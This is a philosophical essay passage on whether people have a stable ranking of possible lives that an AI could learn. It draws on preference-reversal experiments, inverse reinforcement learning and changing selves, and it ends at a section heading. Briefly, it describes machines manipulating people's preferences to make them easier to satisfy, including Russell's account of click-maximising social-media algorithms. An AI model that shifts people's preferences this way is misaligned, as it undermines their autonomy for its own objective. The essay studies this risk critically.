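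Paul concludes that people facing such choices can't imagine each outcome and give it a value, as the usual picture of rational choice requires. She suggests they can instead ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become.

One could reply that Harriet can know *that* she would like something without knowing what it is like. Russell's idea of comparing his DNA with that of durian lovers relies on this. If nearly everyone with her palate loved durian, she would have good reason to expect to love it too. Anton Tupa goes further in a 2006 doctoral thesis, which the essayist Gwern Branwen discusses in *Against utilitarianism*. Tupa doubts that knowing what something is like is evaluative in any important sense, and thinks an ideal judge could assess a life without taking the point of view of the person living it.

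This reply works well for durian, because Harriet only wants to know whether she would enjoy it. It is less convincing for parenthood. She could learn from a survey how satisfied parents are, but their answers would reflect the preferences they have as parents, and part of her decision is whether to acquire those preferences.

### Living the lives in turn

Suppose Harriet has to experience some lives to judge them. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel asks how one viewer could have all the experience she needs. He adds the premise that experiencing one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias.

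If she lives the lives one after another, starting with the library, she arrives at the mine with a librarian's memories. The miner in Life B has never had much time to read and doesn't miss it, but a miner who remembers forty years among books might miss them every day. The viewer would then be experiencing a life that Harriet was not offered.

Sobel thinks amnesia is the most promising solution. The viewer lives one life, forgets it, lives the next, and gets all her memories back at the end. Her memories of earlier lives then don't affect how she experiences later ones, but she can compare the lives only after the memories return. Sobel argues that suddenly remembering a life is very different from living it, especially if her point of view has changed, so she may misjudge a life even though she has lived it.

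He also suspects that the process might drive her insane. We could stipulate that she stays sane, but Muehlhauser and crazy88 reply that anyone who could stay sane might be too unlike the original person to set the standard for that person's good.

Russell asks his viewer to compare only two lives, but the order in which they are shown could still affect the preference. We could test for this by copying Harriet and showing one copy the library first and the other the mine first. If both copies prefer the mine, the order probably didn't matter. If each prefers the life she saw last, we learn how the screening affects her choice but very little about Harriet's own preferences.

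The best reply to Sobel is that the viewer doesn't have to be perfect. A reader of *Against utilitarianism* imagines two people who each live for one day. Alice spends hers reading a good book, and Bob spends his being beaten up by angry baboons. Nobody needs amnesia to see that Alice's day is better. Another reader answers that easy cases prove little. Anyone can see that a computer program whose only instruction is "halt" will halt, but this doesn't refute Alan Turing's proof that no method can correctly determine whether every program halts.

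Gwern and Stephen Campbell both have a point, and together their arguments limit Sobel's conclusion to some pairs of lives. Gwern argues that Sobel's case depends on requiring the judge never to make a mistake, a standard no moral system could meet. Campbell, in a master's thesis that Gwern discusses, proposes comparing lives in pairs and using a points system to deal with ties and circular preferences. He accepts that the ranking will be imprecise, as people's rankings of ice cream flavours are.

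How much imprecision matters depends on what the comparison is for. Muehlhauser and crazy88 distinguish a theory that defines someone's good from a method for finding out what someone values. The theory has to give a plausible answer in every case, while the method can make some mistakes and still be useful. Russell mostly needs the method. In the reply that Gardels prints, Russell calls a machine's predictions about which life a person would prefer highly uncertain and incomplete. But if a viewer could not choose between the lives even in principle, the machine has no correct answer to approximate.

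Eliezer Yudkowsky, who proposed coherent extrapolated volition, questions whether the inside view deserves so much authority. In a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, he says that a version of himself addicted to heroin would think heroin was a great idea, and that he doesn't want this to count as a reason to give it to him. He would rather use his current values to judge the experiences in each life, including the experience of satisfying new desires. This is a good reason not to judge each life only by the values of the person living it. But it doesn't explain how the viewer comes to understand a life she has not lived, and Yudkowsky admits that he has moved Sobel's difficulty elsewhere without solving it.

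### The view from above

Even if one mind could hold all this experience, it might not be able to form a preference. In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Rosati (1995) describes the ideal of a "birds-eye point of view", which would include every point of view a person would have in each of their possible lives. She argues that the ideal is incoherent.

In a review of her article, Kurt Norlin (1995) explains the argument by comparing two choices. Someone who picks liquorice ice cream over peach keeps the same tastes afterwards. Someone who chooses between a life attuned to other people's feelings and a life stubbornly blind to them is also choosing which sensibilities to develop and which to stifle. A normal person can fully appreciate either life only if she is already a certain sort of person. An adviser who could fully appreciate both would have to be so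 changeable that she had no personality of her own, and so no basis for preferring either life.

Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is very hard to imagine, not that she is impossible. Gerald Beaulieu adds, in Gwern's summary of his 1997 thesis, that a good enough memory would let one person appreciate different viewpoints. This is partly right, since people who have lost or found a faith can often remember both outlooks well and say which life they prefer. But they judge from the outlook they have now. Someone who lost a faith and someone who found one may give opposite answers even if their memories are equally good, so memory can help a person understand two lives without making her neutral between them.

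Another of Rosati's arguments would apply even if the adviser were possible. Suppose Harriet freely tells her friends about their faults and lacks the empathy to notice how this makes them feel. Her adviser has to grasp their discomfort fully, so the adviser must have the empathy Harriet lacks. The adviser may then want Harriet to be gentler, but Harriet may not care what the adviser wants. Norlin compares Harriet to a person who hates chocolate and has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of herself would want her to.

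In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu replies to the related complaint that full-information theories identify a person with her current motivations and so can't help her decide what kind of person to be. He treats her personal ideals as part of those motivations. If Harriet is blunt but wishes she were kinder, the adviser's empathy serves something she already wants. This answer is satisfying for people with the right ideals, but if Harriet were proud of her bluntness, she could still dismiss the advice.

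Norlin suggests a more modest theory that Rosati might accept, on which the adviser knows only as much as the person is capable of knowing. Mark Murphy (1999), in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, similarly allows that a theory that requires less information might escape both Sobel's and Rosati's criticisms. However, it is hard to decide how much information such a theory should require.

### How much information is enough?

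Loeb largely agrees with Sobel, but according to Gwern's summary his doubts are more practical. It could take lifetimes to learn everything relevant about one's possible lives, and the verdict might change with each new piece of information. Brandt avoids some of this by limiting the patient to the science of the day. Loeb objects that this makes a person's good depend, implausibly, on the date. If the doctors of Harriet's time believe that coal dust is harmless, and she knows only what they know, she may rank the mine first. It would then count as good for her until researchers discovered that the dust was harmful.

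The obvious fix is to give Harriet the truth about coal dust, whatever her doctors believe. Sidgwick and Railton already do this. But we would have to do the same for every other relevant fact, and the viewer would then know far more than any human being could. Loeb doubts that we can say what such a person would want, because the laws of human psychology don't allow for one. Gwern answers that those laws describe only one of the many kinds of mind that physics allows, so a person with a much larger memory is not impossible.

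Gwern is probably right about what is possible, but that isn't enough to make the comparison work, because there are many ways to enlarge a mind. One could give Harriet a better memory and leave her emotions alone, dampen her emotions so that ten thousand deathbeds didn't overwhelm her, or make her more patient. These enlarged Harriets are all physically possible, but they might rank the same two lives differently, and the instruction to inform her fully doesn't specify which one to create.

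### Does the viewer still speak for Harriet?

We can ask the same question about a Harriet who hasn't been redesigned but has watched for a long time. Suppose she starts at twenty-five and watches ten forty-year lives at normal speed, without ageing. By the end, her own twenty-five years make up about 6 percent of her experience. After a hundred lives, they make up about 0.6 percent. Russell wants an answer "based on who you are now", but by then Harriet might regard the person she was before watching as a distant acquaintance.

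Sobel raises two problems that apply here. First, the viewer's outlook changes as she watches, so Harriet after forty years of viewing may disagree with Harriet after four hundred. Picking one of them seems arbitrary, and combining their views requires some way of weighing them against each other. Second, a viewer who has grown used to magnificent lives may conclude that ordinary Harriet would be better off dead, much as someone might judge their own life after a severe brain injury by comparing it with the life they had before.

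Yudkowsky suspects that this second problem comes from people's known tendency to judge outcomes as gains or losses from where they stand. Losses typically weigh about 2 to 2.5 times as much as equal gains. If we removed this tendency and gave the viewer an accurate model of Harriet's experience, she would see that an improvement which looks trivial from above would be a great joy to Harriet. This would ease the viewer's despair, but by changing her psychology again.

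The limits we remove may also be part of what makes the preferences Harriet's. Murphy quotes Sobel as arguing that these limits are fundamental to "our capacity to value in the ways that we do". Harriet wants to see her parents every week partly because there won't be many more weeks. After four thousand years of viewing, she may have watched so many Sunday lunches that one more makes no difference to her. She would have learned something true about Sunday lunches, but it's doubtful that she would have corrected a mistake in what she originally wanted.

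*Against utilitarianism* quotes David Enoch's example of a watch, which helps to separate learning from mere change. We make sure a watch has a charged battery because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the reading determined the time, any reading would be right, and we would have no such reason to charge the battery. Similarly, if Harriet already has a preference between the two lives, we have a reason to improve the conditions under which she reports it, and to stop when further viewing starts to disturb it. If her verdict itself makes one life better for her, we lose this reason for idealising, and would need another reason to listen to her after eighty years of watching rather than after eighty minutes.

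Railton's adviser is some help with this. She doesn't have to want a weekly lunch herself, because we ask what she wants for a Harriet who does. But she still has to decide how to weigh Harriet's current preferences against her own, and her own will affect that decision. Harriet could instead say in advance which changes she would accept. She might welcome losing her dread of the sea by learning the accident figures, but refuse to let centuries of repetition make her bored with her parents. Yudkowsky's description of coherent extrapolated volition includes a similar condition, that the process should extrapolate people's wishes in the way they wish. Such a condition gives the original Harriet some authority over the viewer, although she has to use it before learning anything from the films.

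In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell lists as an open problem how to decide on behalf of someone whose preferences change over time. He also says that researchers have extended the basic assistance game to people who don't know their own preferences, which could cover Harriet before she tastes durian. The case of the daughter combines both difficulties, because Harriet would be discovering some of her preferences and acquiring others. Her answer at the end of the film wouldn't show which were which.

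### What more time can't fix

Extra time removes the limits that come from quantity. With enough of it, Harriet could watch all 10¹²⁰ lives, see each pair in several media and return to the ones she found difficult. She would also need more memory to keep track of what she had seen. More time would not help her decide which medium to trust when two accurate ones led her to different preferences, live one life without carrying anything into the next, or find a point of view from which she could appreciate two opposed characters and still prefer one.

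Unlimited time would also make one problem worse, because the longer Harriet watches, the less she resembles the person whose preference we wanted to know. Russell's remark that a clear preference would often emerge long before every detail was in place is therefore more important than it looks. Harriet might learn most of what she needs to know about the library and the mine from a month of compressed film, and still be much the same person. But if she is comparing a life with her daughter to a life without her, any film long enough to inform her may also change her mind about what matters.

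## Is there one settled ranking to find?

Watching two films can reveal Harriet's preference only if she already has one. Some preferences do exist before anyone asks about them. In *Desire, Time, and Ethical Weight*, the philosopher Bostrom gives the example of his desire to treat everyone in the world to a chocolate mousse. He had never thought about it until he wrote the paragraph, but for years he would have accepted the ability to do it if offered. He calls such desires *latent*, and most desires are latent most of the time. Russell's model requires Harriet to have something similar on a much larger scale, an implicit ranking of lives that determines what she would say about any two of them.

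Alternatively, she may construct a preference while answering. She would notice whatever the question makes prominent, find some reasons and settle on an answer. Her answer would be definite and sincere, but a slightly different question might have led her to the opposite one.

We can test whether a person has an implicit ranking by asking her to compare the same two things in two ways. If she has one, both methods should give the same order, apart from occasional slips. Psychologists have run this test for more than fifty years, mostly with gambles.

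### Choosing a bet and pricing it

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered people pairs of bets like these:

- **P bet:** a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1.
- **$ bet:** a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2.

Both bets are worth about $3.95 on average. Participants first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. If a person has a single value for each bet, the bet she chose should also get the higher price.

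People often put a higher price on the bet they had not chosen. Of the 173 students in the first experiment, 127 gave the $ bet a higher price every time they had chosen the P bet. Carelessness would have produced errors in both directions, but 144 of the students never made the opposite reversal. They also weren't indifferent when they chose. They rated the strength of their preferences at 2.94 on average, on a scale from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong), and the ratings were just as high when they went on to reverse.

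Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people setting a price for a bet start from the amount they could win and adjust it downward, usually by too little. Starting from $16 leads to a higher price than starting from $4. A choice between two bets has no such starting point, so the chances of winning and the possible losses matter more.

The students may have been bargaining, or not trying very hard because no money was at stake, so the researchers asked another group for buying prices, which people have no reason to inflate. They also gave fourteen students individual instruction, reminded them of their earlier answers, and let them play the bets on a roulette wheel for real money. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1972), they took the experiment to a Las Vegas casino, where a professional dealer ran the game and the players bought their own chips. The last two columns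 below give the rate of each kind of reversal.

| Participants | Price | Money | Chose P bet, priced $ bet higher | Chose $ bet, priced P bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 173 students | Selling | Imaginary | 83% | 6% |
| 66 students | Buying | Imaginary | 51% | 27% |
| 14 students | Selling | Real | 56% | 11% |
| 44 casino players | Selling | Real | 81% | 10% |

The casino players also faced bets that would lose money on average, and could pay the dealer to get out of them. For these bets, the explanation predicts the opposite pattern, because people should start from the large possible loss and pay too much to avoid the $ bet. In 85 of the 112 cases where players had chosen the $ bet, they did later price it as the worse of the two. A habit of asking for high prices can't explain this. In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding as it applied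 to economics, but they reproduced it.

Someone with preferences like these could lose money indefinitely. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed a student who had chosen a safe bet over a risky one three times, but priced the safe one at 400 points each time and the risky one at 500, 650 and 550. If he would also buy at his own prices, he could pay 550 for the risky bet, swap it for the safe bet he prefers, and sell that for 400. He would lose 150 points and could then repeat the cycle.

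But the researchers had picked pairs of bets with nearly equal expected values, designed to bring out the effect. The experiments are good evidence that people lack a stable ranking of options that are close together, but they provide little evidence about options that are far apart. The stakes in Las Vegas were also low. Nobody chose chips worth a dollar or more, and the average player lost $2.36.

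### Wine, chocolate and an irrelevant number

In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec tested whether an obviously irrelevant number could change what people would pay. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. Each student wrote down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars, said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then stated the most they would pay for it. Students with above-median digits offered between 57 and 107 percent more, depending on the product, than those with below-median digits.

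Almost all the students would nevertheless pay more for the better wine than for the ordinary one, and more for the keyboard than for a trackball. The paper's title refers to this pattern, in which the level of the prices was arbitrary but the relations between the prices of similar products were coherent. In further experiments, people said how much they would need to be paid to listen to an unpleasant noise. An initial price affected their answers, but they all asked for more when the noise lasted longer.

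Attempts to repeat these results have had mixed success. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis (2012) found only weak effects on what people would pay for ordinary goods and lotteries. In *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* (2014), Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated an experiment with unpleasant noises and found a much smaller effect than the original study had. So an arbitrary number probably sometimes changes people's valuations, but we shouldn't expect it to double them.

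Coherent arbitrariness matters for Russell's model even if the effect is modest, because it shows that consistent answers are weaker evidence of a settled ranking than they seem. Harriet might answer a hundred questions about lives without contradicting herself merely because she keeps her later answers in line with her first. Her answers would form a ranking, but a different first question might have led to a different ranking.

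### The wrong photograph

Experiments on *choice blindness* test whether people notice when they don't get what they chose. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues introduced them in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005). They showed 120 participants fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. The experimenter then handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it, but on three trials he used sleight of hand to give them the other one.

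Participants noticed about 13 percent of the swaps at the time. Including everyone who later claimed to have suspected something raises the figure to no more than 26 percent. The rest explained why they had preferred a face they had rejected. One man said he liked the woman's earrings, though the woman he had actually chosen wasn't wearing any.

The participants may still have had a preference, since they did choose a face and perhaps forgot which. But in a later experiment by Johansson and colleagues (2013), people who had been tricked into defending a face they hadn't chosen often switched to it when asked to choose again from the same pair, so defending it had changed what they preferred.

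The effect extends beyond faces to moral and political views. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg gave 160 people a questionnaire on moral principles and current issues, and secretly reversed the meaning of two statements after they had answered. When asked to explain their answers, 69 percent accepted at least one reversal, and many argued well for the opposite of what they had marked. Andrés Rieznik and colleagues (2017) ran a political version in Argentina. Their participants also accepted many altered answers, but seem to have kept something of their original views. They were less confident about the altered answers than about their real ones, even when they hadn't noticed the change, and unlike in an earlier Swedish study, the trick didn't affect how they intended to vote.

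### From bets to lives

These findings may apply less to whole lives, because lives matter more than wine. Harriet has known her parents and her sister for eighteen years, so she has had much more opportunity to form a preference about losing touch with them than about a 33 percent chance of $16. The Argentine result also suggests that people have some views that an experimenter can't easily change.

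On the other hand, she has had practice at choosing between products, but not between lives. A life also has many more features than a bet, so a question could make any of many more things prominent. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people give extra weight to whatever comes in the same units as the answer. They expect, for example, that the sum a plaintiff asks for has too much influence on a jury's award. If we asked Harriet what salary would persuade her to take each job, she might think mainly about money and put the mine first. If we asked which life she would rather have, she might think about her lungs and choose the library. A machine that learned from her salary demands would then try to give her a different life than a machine that learned from her choices.

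With Russell's films, Harriet makes a choice instead of naming a price, which avoids this particular conflict. But if her choice and her price differ, we need some further reason to count the choice as her preference and the price as a mistake.

Judging by the laboratory results, Harriet probably has stable preferences about some large differences between lives, such as whether she is in constant pain, and about small improvements to a life that is otherwise the same. She is much more likely to construct a preference on the spot when each life is better in a different way. Many of the choices people want help with are of this kind.

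### Two careers and a small raise

Sometimes people fail to construct a preference at all. Suppose Harriet has watched films of Life A, in which she is a librarian, and Life C, in which she cooks on cargo ships, and she is torn. People who are torn in this way are often not indifferent, as the *small-improvement argument* shows.

Let A+ be the library life with an extra £500 a year. Harriet prefers A+ to A. If she were indifferent between A and C, transitivity would require her to prefer A+ to C as well. But she is still torn between A+ and C, so she isn't indifferent between A and C. Since she doesn't prefer either one, her preferences are incomplete.

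The argument is easy to confuse with ordinary indecision, so a case of real indifference is a useful comparison. If Harriet is indifferent between two identical tins of soup, a one-penny discount on either should make her prefer that tin.

Gaps like this leave Harriet's preferences less informative but still orderly. With "torn" as a fourth possible answer, she can answer the three questions about the three lives in 64 ways. Of these, 29 are transitive: the 13 complete rankings and 16 with at least one gap. We can represent a gap by using several utility functions and counting her as preferring one life to another only if every function scores it higher. One function might give A, A+ and C scores of 6, 6.1 and 9, and another might give them 8, 8.1 and 5. Both score A+ above A, but C scores highest on the first and lowest on the second.

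Ruth Chang interprets such cases differently in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002). Her argument is about which of two things is *better*, and she denies that better, worse and equally good are the only possibilities. Two things can also be *on a par*, meaning they are comparable although none of those three relations holds. She compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Mozart was clearly more creative than a bad painter she calls Talentlessi, and we can imagine a series of painters, each slightly better than the last, that runs from Talentlessi to Michelangelo. Chang thinks that such a small improvement can't make two comparable artists incomparable. If so, Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable too. Yet neither was more creative, and they weren't equally creative either, because a small improvement to one wouldn't make him the better.

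As with Heathwood's series of ever longer and slightly worse lives, steps that each look harmless may not be harmless together, especially if "comparable" has no sharp boundary. For Harriet, parity and incompleteness have much the same result anyway, because neither lets us give each life a single number.

Defenders of complete preferences have a simpler explanation, which is that Harriet is just uncertain. She ranks one life above the other, or ranks them exactly equal, but she can't tell which. Suppose that, for all she knows, A could be anywhere from 10 units worse than C to 10 units better, with every difference equally likely. If the raise adds half a unit, the probability that the library is better rises only from 50 to 52.5 percent, so it's no surprise that she still can't say which is better.

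This explains well why she can't tell, but not why she remains torn about what to *do*. The raise increases her expected gain from choosing the library from zero to half a unit, so someone who was merely uncertain in this way should take the library job. But many people wouldn't feel that £500 had settled a choice between two careers.

In another of Chang's cases, someone tastes coffee and tea and finds that neither tastes better to her. A slightly more fragrant cup of the tea would taste better than the first tea, but still not better than the coffee. She has both drinks in front of her, so it's hard to see what she could be missing. The same is true of Harriet after the films, even if she was ignorant about the ships before. If she is still torn after an ideal comparison, the defender has to say that she has a preference which neither the films nor her own reactions can reveal. That's possible,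 but the only reason to believe it seems to be that the model requires it.

### Preferences and mistakes

If Harriet does have a complete ranking, a machine will have to learn it mostly by watching what she does. Russell helped found the field that studies this problem, called *inverse reinforcement learning*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program is given a reward function, which scores actions in each situation, and learns how to behave. In the inverse problem, it tries to work out the reward function from observed behaviour.

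This is difficult even if Harriet is perfectly rational. Her behaviour depends on what she wants, what she believes and how much she cares about the future. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that we can't recover all three from behaviour without further assumptions. Harriet might take the job in the mine because she badly wants her sister to become a doctor, because she thinks coal dust is harmless, or because she hardly cares what happens to her after fifty.

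People also tend to discount the future *hyperbolically*: they are very impatient about a short delay now but much less so about the same delay further off. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that for such people, inverse reinforcement learning generally can't learn enough about the reward function to work out the best course of action. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), they also work out how far a person's behaviour can depart from the usual models before a machine using those models draws false conclusions.

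Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider what happens if we make no assumption about how rational the person is. They describe a person as a pair (*p*, *R*), where *R* is a reward function and *p* is a *planner*. The planner takes a reward function and produces a policy, which is a complete set of instructions for what to do in every situation. All the person's skill, bias and confusion is in the planner. The machine observes only the policy, π, and has to find a pair for which

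*p*(*R*) = π.

The trouble is that any reward function will do. For any *R*, we can define a planner that produces Harriet's actual behaviour whatever she wants. Three pairs are particularly simple:

- Harriet gets a reward for doing exactly what she does, and always takes the most rewarding action.
- She wants nothing at all, and her planner produces this behaviour regardless.
- She gets a penalty for doing exactly what she does, and always takes the least rewarding action.

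Any sensible explanation of Harriet's behaviour also has an exact opposite that fits equally well. The reversed planner −*p* follows the rule −*p*(*R*) = *p*(−*R*), so if *p*(*R*) = π, then −*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π. A Harriet who wants her sister to become a doctor and plans fairly well therefore behaves exactly like a Harriet who wants to prevent it and plans equally badly. More observation can't separate them, because they do the same thing in every possible situation. The machine's mistake could also be very serious. Whatever it does, there is some reward function consistent with everything it has seen under which its result is at least half as bad as the worst possible.

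Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do with this sort of problem, doesn't help here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Reversing an explanation adds only a couple of minus signs, so the reversed version is about as simple as the original. The three pairs above are among the simplest possible, because each needs little more than a record of what Harriet does.

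They also argue that the correct explanation is probably more complicated, since it has to include the details of Harriet's biases. We would have to know how much irrelevant numbers affect what she will pay, and why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, not just that people in general are affected. They acknowledge that this part of the argument is a conjecture. The results about simplicity also assume a reasonable programming language, because one could invent a language in which any chosen explanation was short.

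### Kasparov resigns

When Lucas Perry asked Russell about this argument in the podcast interview about Russell's book, Russell gave the example of Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion. It is logically possible that Kasparov wanted to lose every game he played, but was so irrational that he kept making excellent moves, and then failed in the same way whenever he tried to look unhappy about winning. Russell traces the idea to the philosopher Donald Davidson and doesn't find it very worrying.

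Russell asks us to consider positions in which Kasparov can checkmate his opponent in one obvious move. If Kasparov always resigned in those positions, it would make no sense to say that he wanted to win. Similarly, someone who takes a $1,000 bill over a lump of coal prefers the money. Insisting that they want the coal but are too stupid to choose it would make the word "preference" meaningless. Russell therefore assumes *minimal rationality*, meaning that people will generally make the obvious choice when there is one. We can start from these cases and work back to harder ones. For example, Lee Sedol lost at Go to the program AlphaGo because he couldn't calculate the winning moves, not because he wanted to lose.

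Armstrong and Mindermann can accept most of this. They conclude that a machine needs what they call *normative assumptions*, which it can't learn from observation alone. They think people must share some of these assumptions, because we often agree about one another's preferences. Minimal rationality is such an assumption. Russell says the disagreement is probably a matter of emphasis.

How far minimal rationality takes us depends on how many choices are obvious. It easily rules out the idea that Kasparov wants to lose at chess. It helps much less with Lichtenstein and Slovic's gamblers, who strongly preferred one bet when choosing but put a higher price on the other. To say which response was the mistake, we need a more detailed view of rationality, and people disagree about what that view should be. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which people disagreed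 about what was rational in Allais's problem, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

Choices between lives are seldom obvious, and people rarely make them directly. As Russell points out, we make most choices within a hierarchy of commitments. He was answering Perry's questions, instead of trading stocks on his phone, because he had agreed to the interview, which he had done because he had written a book. If Harriet gets up for work on a wet Tuesday, this is evidence that she is committed to her job, but not that she compared life as a librarian with life at sea that morning. A machine would learn more from the few occasions when she reconsiders the commitment, but she is most likely to be torn then.

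### The Russian nobleman

Even a complete ranking that a machine could discover might not last. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit describes a young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and he can revoke it only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think he no longer exists. In middle age he loses them and asks her to let him revoke the document.

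The two men have opposed whole-life preferences about the same estates, and neither is confused. Parfit thinks the wife might reasonably feel that she made her promise to the young man, and that the older one can't release her from it.

A machine that served one person for decades would often be in the wife's position. In *If We Succeed*, Russell asks which version of the person it should help, "H2022, H2035, or some time-averaged H". He can't rule out changes of preference, because babies have to acquire their adult preferences somehow. He thinks children may do so partly by observing the people around them and adopting preferences that would explain those people's behaviour.

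Serving only the later person is also dangerous, because a machine could gradually change Harriet's preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy, and then satisfy them. Russell thinks something like this has already happened on social media. In his account, the algorithms that select what people see were meant to maximise clicks, and they did this by making people's preferences more extreme, because people with more extreme preferences are more predictable.

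Serving only the person's present preferences would avoid this, but it sometimes seems too rigid. Harriet at eighteen may have no idea what will matter to her at fifty, and it would be strange if her retirement had to be planned around her teenage contempt for gardening.

### Painting the wall

One could instead weight each preference according to how long the person holds it. Bostrom argues for this with an imaginary case in which Alice and Bob each live for two hours. Alice wants a certain wall to be yellow the whole time. Bob wants it blue for the first hour and green for the second. Long after they are both dead, you have to paint the wall a single colour, and you care only about satisfying their desires.

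If duration doesn't matter, all three colours are equally good, since each satisfies one desire. But blue or green would give Bob only half of what he wanted over his life, while yellow would give Alice everything she wanted. Bostrom thinks treating these as equally good would give Bob more weight than Alice merely because he changed his mind. He therefore proposes that a desire's weight is proportional to its duration, other things being equal. If we count each minute as one unit, yellow gets 120 and blue and green get 60 each. With three people like Bob, blue and green would get 180 each, so either would be better than yellow.

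Bostrom objects to the reply that only Bob's latest desire counts. He argues that, in special relativity, whether one of Bob's desires is already in the past can depend on how fast an observer is moving, so someone could escape an obligation to Bob by travelling in a fast enough spaceship. The objection is ingenious, but it doesn't apply to the nobleman's wife, because she lives in the same house as her husband.

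In her case, weighting desires by duration gives a clear but not very satisfying answer. If the nobleman is a socialist from twenty to thirty-five and a contented landowner from then until seventy, the landowner's desires get more weight because he holds them for 35 years rather than 15. Bostrom also lets a desire's weight depend on other features, including how strong and how well informed it is, so the young man's desires might still outweigh the landowner's if he cared much more. But the wife has to decide when her husband is perhaps forty-five, and she doesn't know how long either of them will live or whether he will change his mind again.

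### An average of selves

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew gives a more general proposal. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, treats the past, present and future versions of a person rather like members of a group, and combines their utilities in a weighted average. If *uᵢ* is the utility function of self *i* and *wᵢ* is that self's weight, the value of an option *x* is

U(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x),

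where the weights add up to 1. Serving only the present self is the special case in which that self has all the weight.

One of his examples is Aneri, who must choose between training as a police officer and working as a conservation officer. She now values making her own decisions almost as much as conformity, so the conservation job would suit her better. But people's values tend to adapt to their work. If she joins the police, she will probably come to value conformity more, and police work will then suit her new values very slightly better than the conservation job suits her present ones.

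We can put illustrative numbers on this. Suppose Aneri's present self gives the conservation job 8 and the police job 5. If she takes the conservation job, her values won't change, so her future self will also give it 8. If she joins the police, her future self will give that job 8.2. With a weight of *w* on her present self and the rest on her future self, the conservation job scores 8 and the police job scores

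5w + 8.2(1 − w) = 8.2 − 3.2w.

Aneri should choose conservation unless *w*, the weight on her present self, is below 0.0625. Pettigrew's method lets her take the change in her values into account without simply deferring to her future values.

Macintosh (1993), in *Persons and the Satisfaction of Preferences*, had already objected to giving foreseen preferences this kind of authority. He imagines someone who wants to spend all his money on films, but knows that at fifty he will wish he had bought a house. If this man chose by both preferences, he would have to prefer films to the house and the house to films, and nobody can maximise with contradictory preferences. A weighted average avoids this difficulty by using the strength of each preference to produce a single ranking.

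Macintosh also asks why it should matter to someone now that he will later get what he doesn't care about now. This question is harder to answer. Pettigrew could say that most people care about their future selves, but then their present whole-life preferences already include this concern, and the average adds nothing. If Aneri doesn't care what the police officer she might become would think, it isn't clear why she should accept an average that includes that officer's preferences.

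We also need a common scale to weight the selves' utilities, because the zero and unit of each self's utility function are arbitrary. Pettigrew devotes a chapter to whether we can compare utilities between different selves. If we stretch the scale of Aneri's future police officer self by 10 percent, for example, her 8.2 becomes 9.02, and the police job now ranks first whenever Aneri's present self has less than about a quarter of the weight. We can't tell from either self's choices which scale is right.

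Averaging can also favour changing a person into someone easier to please. If a machine could turn Aneri into a person who gave the police job 20, that job would rank first even if her present self had three-quarters of the weight. We could give no weight to selves that result from manipulation, but we would then need to distinguish manipulation from the ordinary influence of colleagues. Pettigrew's proposal helps organise the problem once we have chosen the weights and the scale, but it is implausible that Aneri had the resulting ranking all along.

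### When one ranking is close enough

A single ranking can still be a good approximation in many cases. We can treat Harriet as having one ranking when its gaps and changes wouldn't affect the decision, just as physicists treat the Earth as a sphere when the mountains don't matter. To check this for a given pair of lives, we can ask her to choose between them and then rate each one separately, add a small bonus to the life she didn't choose and ask again, and repeat the questions a year later.

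If she compares Life A with a life of chronic pain and loneliness, she will almost certainly give the same answer every time. If she compares it with the cargo-ship life, she may rate one life higher but choose the other, or find that adding a small bonus makes no difference. The young nobleman would answer firmly and consistently for years, and then give the opposite answer.

The approximation is also better when the results arrive soon. When Harriet asks for coffee, her preferences won't change much before she drinks it, so a machine can safely ignore her future selves. When she asks for help choosing a career, her preferences may change a great deal, and the career itself may change them. For decisions like this, a machine would do better to keep several rankings, including ones she might come to have, and rely on what they have in common. All of them may well put keeping her health above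 losing it for nothing, with the choice between the library and the sea still left to her.

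## Do parts of one mind have preferences of their own?

When Harriet is torn between the library and the sea, she might say that part of her wants to stay near her parents and part of her wants to leave. People often talk this way, usually without meaning that their minds contain other people, but some philosophers, economists and psychologists have meant something close to that. If they are right, Harriet may have several rankings of her future lives at once, while the film test calls for only one.

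Suppose Harriet, who has become a ship's cook, faces a smaller conflict. One morning she decides to stop smoking, and at eleven that night she smokes a cigarette.

### Three readings of one cigarette

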